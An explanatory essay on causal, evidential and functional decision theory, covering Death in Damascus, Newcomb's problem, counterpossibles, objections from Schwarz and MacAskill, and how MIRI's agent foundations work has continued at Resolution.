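If the agent is 90% confident that she will stay, fleeing looks much better. But she knows that she tends to do what looks better, so she should now think it more likely that she will flee, and therefore more likely that Death will be in Aleppo. She then has to recalculate. If she adjusts her confidence gradually, she stops when the two options are equally good, at a probability of 0.5005 for staying and 0.4995 for fleeing. Brian Skyrms developed this model of deliberation, and James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius use it.

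Joyce and Arntzenius disagree about what the equilibrium means. Joyce holds that an agent who reaches it may do anything she likes, including tossing a coin with any bias. She may regret her choice afterwards, but he doesn't think the regret shows that it was irrational. Arntzenius thinks the regret does count against the choice. On his view, causal decision theory determines only how confident she should be that she will stay, not which act is rational.

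Soares and Levinstein assume that the agent chooses with a mental coin whose bias matches her probabilities. Death also foresees how the coin will land, so she dies every time, and just under half the time she has also wasted a dollar on fleeing. V is 0 for staying and −1 for fleeing, so evidential decision theory advises her to stay and save the dollar. Functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein defend, gives the same advice. A dollar is a small loss, but the values in the table are strange. U is $499.50 for each option even though the agent is certain that she will die, because U is calculated as if Death's whereabouts were unconnected with where she goes.

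The case is easier if Death cannot foresee how a fair coin will land. Tossing one gives her an even chance of surviving, and once she has decided to toss it, she has no reason to prefer either city. Paul Weirich and Harper use such cases to argue for a requirement of ratifiability: an option should still have the highest U on the assumption that the agent takes it. Neither city passes this test in the original story, but tossing the unpredictable coin does. However, an agent who has no coin, or whose coin Death can predict, still has to choose.

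Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples are less symmetrical. In one that Fusco discusses, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and also ruins their aim, but Mary thinks she probably doesn't have it. Suppose a hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. She gives herself a 10% chance of shooting, and puts the probability of the lesion at 0.9 if she shoots and 0.1 if she doesn't. Her overall probability of having the lesion is then 0.18, so U for shooting is 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 30 = 2.8, and according to the theory she should shoot. But if she decides to shoot, she will think she is very likely to miss.

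Egan thinks Mary clearly shouldn't shoot. In Skyrms's model, shooting looks worse to her as she leans towards it, and with these figures she becomes indifferent when her probability of shooting reaches about 0.19. On Joyce's view, the theory then no longer requires her to shoot, but it still doesn't forbid it.

Egan suggests using the probability of each conditional given that the agent does the act. But by Gibbard and Harper's lemma, that probability equals P(S given A), so, as Fusco points out, the repaired theory is evidential decision theory. It recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, although Egan agrees with causal decision theorists that the agent should take both boxes. Fusco also proves that replacing outcomes with chances, as Lewis did, does not help.

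Gallow and David Barnett have a rule that gives definite answers. In a choice between two options, the agent assumes she will take one and works out how much better the other would be. She does this for each option and chooses the one with the smaller shortfall. In the Damascus variant, the shortfall is 999 for staying and 1,001 for fleeing, so the agent stays. Mary's shortfall is 26 for shooting and 6 for not shooting, so she doesn't shoot. The rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

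Gallow has Erica point out that following the rule can leave you poorer. In the example, envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. People who take X average $10, but they would have got only $10 more by taking Y. People who take Y always get $20, but they would have averaged $70 more by taking X. The rule therefore requires you to take X. Following Skyrms's equilibrium is hardly better, since you would take X seven times in eight and average $11.25. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can at least say that she took all the money there was, but Chloe can say only that people who take X forgo less than people who take Y. Rhys Borchert and Jack Spencer argued in 2024 that solutions to such unstable cases are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

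### If the laws of nature settle what you will do

Under deterministic laws, the past and the laws together settle everything later, including every choice. So if someone had chosen differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis's 1979 account of nearness between possible worlds keeps the past the same until shortly before the choice and allows a small violation of the actual laws. Causal decision theorists usually rely on it because it keeps the contents of Newcomb's box the same whichever choice is made.

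Arif Ahmed turned it into a counterexample, which McNamara works through. L is the proposition that certain deterministic laws are true, and you are almost certain of L. You must choose between a bet that pays $1 if L is true and a bet that pays $1 if L is false. You have no influence over the laws of nature, so you should take the first. To see what U recommends, suppose that you are 99% sure of L and 90% sure you will bet on L, that you treat L and your choice of bet as independent, and that if L is false, it would be false whichever bet you took.

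| Situation | Probability | Bet on L would pay | Bet against L would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you bet on it | 0.891 | $1 | $1 |
| L is true and you bet against it | 0.099 | $0 | $0 |
| L is false | 0.010 | $0 | $1 |

In the first row, a small miracle makes L false in the nearest world where you bet against it, so you would have won that bet too. In the second row, L is also false in the nearest world where you bet on it, so you would have lost either way. U is therefore $0.891 for betting on L and $0.901 for betting against it, so the theory recommends betting against something you are 99% sure of.

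Cian Dorr would keep the laws fixed and let the past differ in microscopic ways. In his example, Frank has devoted his career to defending L. On Lewis's account, if anyone had so much as handed Frank some water during a debate, L would have been false and Frank would have spent his working life defending an error. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz replies that Dorr's account faces a similar problem, because someone who has devoted his life to a very detailed and true hypothesis about the past would be in the same position.

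McNamara's solution is to let the context determine what stays the same. Each context makes certain questions salient, and those questions must have the same answers in the nearest world as in the actual world. When you are betting on L, the salient question is whether L is true, so if L is true in a world, it must also be true in the worlds nearest to it. U is then $0.99 for betting on L and $0.01 for betting against it.

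One-boxers could use this flexibility to argue that the salient question in Newcomb's problem is whether the predictor was right. McNamara has a principled reply, because he lets facts about causation constrain the conditionals. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and it lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" is true because accepting would not have affected the coin. Your bet doesn't affect the laws either. But your choice in Newcomb's problem does affect whether the prediction is right, so nothing requires you to hold that fixed. The drawback is that conditionals can no longer explain what causation is, as Lewis hoped they would, because causal facts already help to determine which conditionals are true.

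Adam Elga argued in 2022 that no way of supposing an act will avoid the trouble, and Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out his proof. You are confident of a deterministic theory D. H says that the distant past was such that, if D is true, you raise your hand. In one problem you bet on D by raising your hand or against D by keeping it down. The other problem is like Newcomb's: you get a million if H is true, whatever you do, and a thousand more for keeping your hand down. A causal decision theorist wants to raise her hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second. This requires two things:

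- P(D, supposing hand up) is greater than P(not-D, supposing hand down). Otherwise she would not bet on D.
- P(H, supposing hand down) is at least P(H, supposing hand up). Otherwise a small enough bonus would not persuade her to keep her hand down.

Elga assumes that supposing an act never gives any probability to a combination that D rules out. So, supposing her hand is up, H is true whenever D is, so P(H) is at least P(D). Supposing her hand is down, H can be true only if D is false, so P(not-D) is at least P(H). Together, these imply that P(not-D, supposing hand down) is at least P(D, supposing hand up), which contradicts the first requirement.

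Fusco replies that the proof starts from the same probabilities in both problems. A causal decision theorist who deliberates as Skyrms describes changes her probabilities as she leans towards an act, and she leans towards different acts in the two problems. The two requirements then apply to different probabilities and no longer conflict. This defence depends on the model of deliberation that Joyce and Arntzenius apply to Death in Damascus, so a critic who rejects that model has no reason to accept the defence.

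## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute keep from these papers, and what did it reject?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied how to align smarter-than-human artificial intelligence with human interests. Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that this task requires an account of ideal decision-making, and that neither evidential nor causal decision theory supplies one. Newcomb's predictor is also less fanciful when the agent is a computer program, since anyone with a copy of the program can run it and see what it chooses. MIRI's proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), keeps Gibbard and Harper's formula for expected utility but changes what the agent supposes when weighing an act.

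### From King Solomon to functional decision theory

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), one of FDT's two predecessors, starts from a story of Gibbard and Harper's. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife but fears a revolt. Unlike charismatic kings, uncharismatic kings often do such things and often face revolts, but the people revolt because of the kings' sneaky bearing, not because of the deed. Sending for the woman would therefore be evidence of a coming revolt without helping to cause one. Gibbard and Harper remark in passing that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon", and Yudkowsky tries to show that it does not.

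Yudkowsky's own version is about chewing gum instead of a king. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it, yet chewers die more often because most of them have the gene. Timeless decision theory recommends chewing the gum and taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. He had already summarised the rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009): choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out.

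Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became updateless decision theory, without drawing on Gibbard and Harper. Dai imagines the agent as a program S that must return an output for each input. The universe is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places, and S should return whatever output makes the larger program go best. Suppose S has $100, a coin lands heads, and someone asks S for the $100. If the coin had landed tails, a predictor would have paid S $10,000, provided it had predicted that S would hand over the $100 on heads. Once S has seen heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but S pays because it still counts the tails branch. If the predictor is perfect, a program that pays ends up with nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way.

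Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's.

### The same formula with a different supposition

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares take their general definition of expected utility from Gibbard and Harper. They say the evidential, causal and functional theories differ only in how they interpret "if the agent chose this act". The evidential theory uses conditional probabilities. The other two use subjunctive conditionals, which Soares and Levinstein write in nearly the same way. In the table, F is the agent's decision function, which takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act.

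| Theory | What the agent supposes | Expected utility of A |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "I do this physical act, A" | Sum, over every state S, of P(A > S) × the value of A in S |
| Functional | "My decision function gives the output A" | Sum, over every state S, of P((F outputs A) > S) × the value of A in S |

The new supposition changes the result in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent imagines a different act and changes only its effects, so the prediction stays the same. A functional agent imagines a different output of F, which changes both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These are the same values as under V, although FDT does not treat the act as evidence.

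Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the output and the prediction subjunctive dependence, and explain it with two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be confident that the other does too, because both displays depend on the same mathematical function, although neither calculator influences the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. A functional agent lets everything that depends on the output of F vary, including the ordinary effects of the act, and holds the rest fixed.

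A prediction can be accurate without depending on F. In an example from Soares and Levinstein, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed functional agent who knows this takes both boxes, because no output of F would have changed her eye colour.

FDT departs further from Gibbard and Harper when both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees the million and maximizes either V or U will also take the other $1,000, while an agent who follows FDT will leave it. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the prediction is that the agent will take one box on seeing it full. By Yudkowsky and Soares's method, the agent still compares outputs as if she had not yet seen the box. The output "take one" is worth about $990,000 and "take both" $11,000, because an agent whose function returns "take both" will usually find the box empty. Yudkowsky and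 Soares compare her to a hitchhiker dying in the desert, whose driver will rescue him only if she foresees that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city.

MIRI kept the form of the 1978 formula, but its theory, FDT, sometimes judges an act by something other than what would happen if the agent did it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his referee report on an earlier version of the paper, Schwarz (2018) observes that if the disagreement were only about what would happen if the agent took one box, FDT would be a special case of the theory of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper. But FDT sometimes assesses an act through situations in which the agent never performs it. When the agent sees two full boxes, for example, the case for taking only one includes the small chance of seeing an empty box and taking both. That is not what would happen if the agent took only one box, because "If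 I did A, I would do A" is trivially true.

### Taking one box and smoking

Yudkowsky and Soares read Gibbard and Harper as holding that no rational agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in a case where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. She must either take both boxes and smoke, as the causal theory advises, or take one box and not smoke, as the evidential theory advises. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion case, smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. In both problems, something the agent can't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000.

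The institute's argument that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ comes from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. A causal agent would accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the predictor's forecast, because it would raise her chance of the million from about 1% to 99%. She would refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, because it would deprive her of a pleasure and leave her risk of cancer unchanged. According to FDT, the cases differ because the predictor models her decision function and the lesion does not, so FDT recommends taking one box and smoking.

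A two-boxer can accept all of this and still take both boxes once the predictor has made her forecast. To argue from the commitment to the choice, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave as though you had bound yourself. In support, they point out that by the causal theory's own standard, its followers should stop using it in future problems of this kind, which they regard as disqualifying. The causal decision theorists James Joyce and Simon Burgess accept that consequence but deny that it counts against the theory.

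Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the lesion case. If every agent facing it followed evidential decision theory, none would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. They prefer a case in which a woman has heard a rumour that her house has a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay.

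Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is free of termites, so V is −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing. The evidential agent therefore pays, and the tickle defence doesn't help, because she would pay even with perfect knowledge of her own motives. But paying doesn't remove termites. If p is the probability that she has them, then under both the causal and the functional theory, refusing is worth −$1,000,000p and paying is worth $1,000 less, so FDT differs from the evidential theory.

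### Death's appointment, with a coin for sale

When fleeing Damascus costs $1, an agent who follows FDT stays and keeps the dollar, because if her decision function returned "flee", Death would be waiting in Aleppo.

The advice matters more in a case that Soares and Levinstein take from Arif Ahmed. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers the agent, for $1, a coin whose toss Death cannot predict. Tossing it to choose a city gives her an even chance of survival, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. She should not buy it under the causal formula, because Death's location is already settled and, whatever she believes about it, at least one city has a U of $500 or more. Under the functional formula, each city is worth nothing because Death would be there too, so she should buy the coin. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory gets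 this case wrong.

Soares and Levinstein also give a case that does not depend on how an undecided agent deliberates. The agent can go to either city or climb Mount Olympus. In either city, surviving is worth $1,000 to her and dying is worth nothing. On Olympus, surviving is worth −$1, but dying is worth $500 because she gets to talk with the gods. Wherever Death is waiting, either city is worth more to her than the mountain. If he is in one of the cities, that city is worth $0, the other $1,000, and Olympus −$1. If he is on Olympus, each city is worth $1,000 and Olympus $500.

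 Every standard causal theory therefore forbids the climb. A functional agent expects Death wherever she goes, so she climbs and collects $500.

### When the supposition is impossible

All these results depend on what would be true if F gave another output, but F is a fixed function. If it returns "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. A conditional that begins "If F returned 'both boxes' for that input" is therefore a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible.

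Stalnaker's selection function sends every impossible supposition to the absurd world, where everything is true. If F actually returns "one box", then "if F returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" and "if F returned 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full" are both true. An agent who knew F's output would give both conditionals a probability of 1. The formula would then value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 + $1,000 = $1,002,000, which is more than the boxes could contain. In his letter, Stalnaker sets aside "the absurd case" when he describes the numbers P(A > S) as a probability distribution. He could do so because someone who will in fact take one box could still have taken both, but for FDT every output except the actual one is an absurd case.

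Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to the causal theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. The comparison is imperfect, because a mathematician studying an open conjecture doesn't yet know that it is false, whereas the functional agent may be almost certain that F returns "one box" and must still say what would follow if it did not.

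MIRI researchers tried to supply the missing account. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one method based on graphs and another based on proof search. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a graph of what depends on F. Calculating with the graph is straightforward, but they have no general method for constructing it. For now, the theorist has to draw the arrow from F to the prediction by hand, and the recommendation to take one box depends on that arrow. Soares and Levinstein also concede that "for fdt to be successful, a more worked out theory is necessary", both of counterpossibles and of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together.

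Schwarz doubts that the gap is easy to fill. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from an impossible supposition, and every statement follows from one. If the agent instead stays certain of arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, her probabilities are no longer coherent. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is also covered by Joyce's representation theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from axioms about preference and belief. Incoherent probabilities would undermine that claim.

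Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), is more optimistic, although he favours the causal theory. "My decision function" can mean the particular function I actually use, or whichever function I use in the situation under discussion. On the second reading, "if my decision function returned 'both boxes'" is an ordinary supposition, since I could have been someone with a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, who don't know what function they follow, and still yields FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem, the lesion case and Damascus.

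It is less clear that this works for two prisoners who reason alike. If one had used a different function, the other might still have used the old one, and then FDT would lose its basis for recommending cooperation.

The impossible reading applies again to an artificial agent that can inspect its own code and is certain which function it runs. Kocurek surveys several existing accounts for such agents, including some that add impossible worlds to Stalnaker's possible ones. He favours treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. The probabilities stay coherent because the theorist can state the laws of probability with the ordinary meaning of "not", even if the agent is reasoning with another meaning. This answers one of Schwarz's worries, but the agent still must decide which of the many possible reinterpretations are relevant.

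*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids counterpossibles. Its agent conditions on its own action, as in evidential decision theory, but its beliefs about its own policy are tied to its beliefs about similar agents around it, so it can account for their similarity without supposing anything impossible.

### Blackmail, a bomb and the measure of success

Other objections would remain even if someone solved the problem of counterpossibles. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

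One reader replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, someone who follows FDT can never be in this position. Schwarz answered that he meant a very reliable predictor who is sometimes wrong. He grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, since they face less blackmail. But he thinks a fairer test is how well a theory does across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, and he expects the causal theory to do better on that test. He also suggests that a designer who wants an agent to resist blackmail could give a causal agent a vengeful streak instead.

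Another reply, from LessWrong user dxu, is that "you" might be only the hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast, in which case refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, shows that a version of dxu's idea does not require FDT. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness the simulation would be conscious too. The participant then could not tell whether she was the simulation, whose choice does cause the box to be filled, so the causal theory would recommend taking one box. Neal defends taking both boxes when the predictor is one that people could build today, which would rely on statistical patterns.

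Schwarz gives a second case in which FDT seems to do badly even by its own standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so under FDT he should have children. Someone in his position who followed causal decision theory would have no children and be happier.

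In a 2019 critique, the philosopher William MacAskill described a case with higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb. FDT still recommends the left box, by the same argument as for the transparent boxes. People disposed to take the left box save $100 and almost never find a bomb, so the disposition is better on average unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill objects that this average doesn't help someone who is looking at the bomb.

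He also questions the calculator example. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours shows one. Whether it computes the same function seems to depend on how its users read the display, yet under FDT such questions can matter a great deal. Soares and Levinstein's partial answer is that an agent can infer some of the dependencies from her own conditional probabilities.

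### Who continues the work

MIRI no longer has a team working on these questions. Its Agent Foundations group, which studied the theory of rational agents, left in mid-2024. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the group, had come to doubt that such research would produce results before much more capable AI arrived. Abram Demski, a member, described the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* and looked for ways to continue independently.

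Several former members have since regrouped at Resolution, a nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research organisation Timaeus. Clark (2026) reported its launch, under its original name Sequent, in *Import AI 461* in June 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced the team, which consists of himself, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen names updateless and functional decision theory among the work they want to build on. The projects he lists concern concepts, trust between agents and better foundations for game theory, and none is specifically about counterpossibles. He expects the research to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and the team will try using AI to speed it up.
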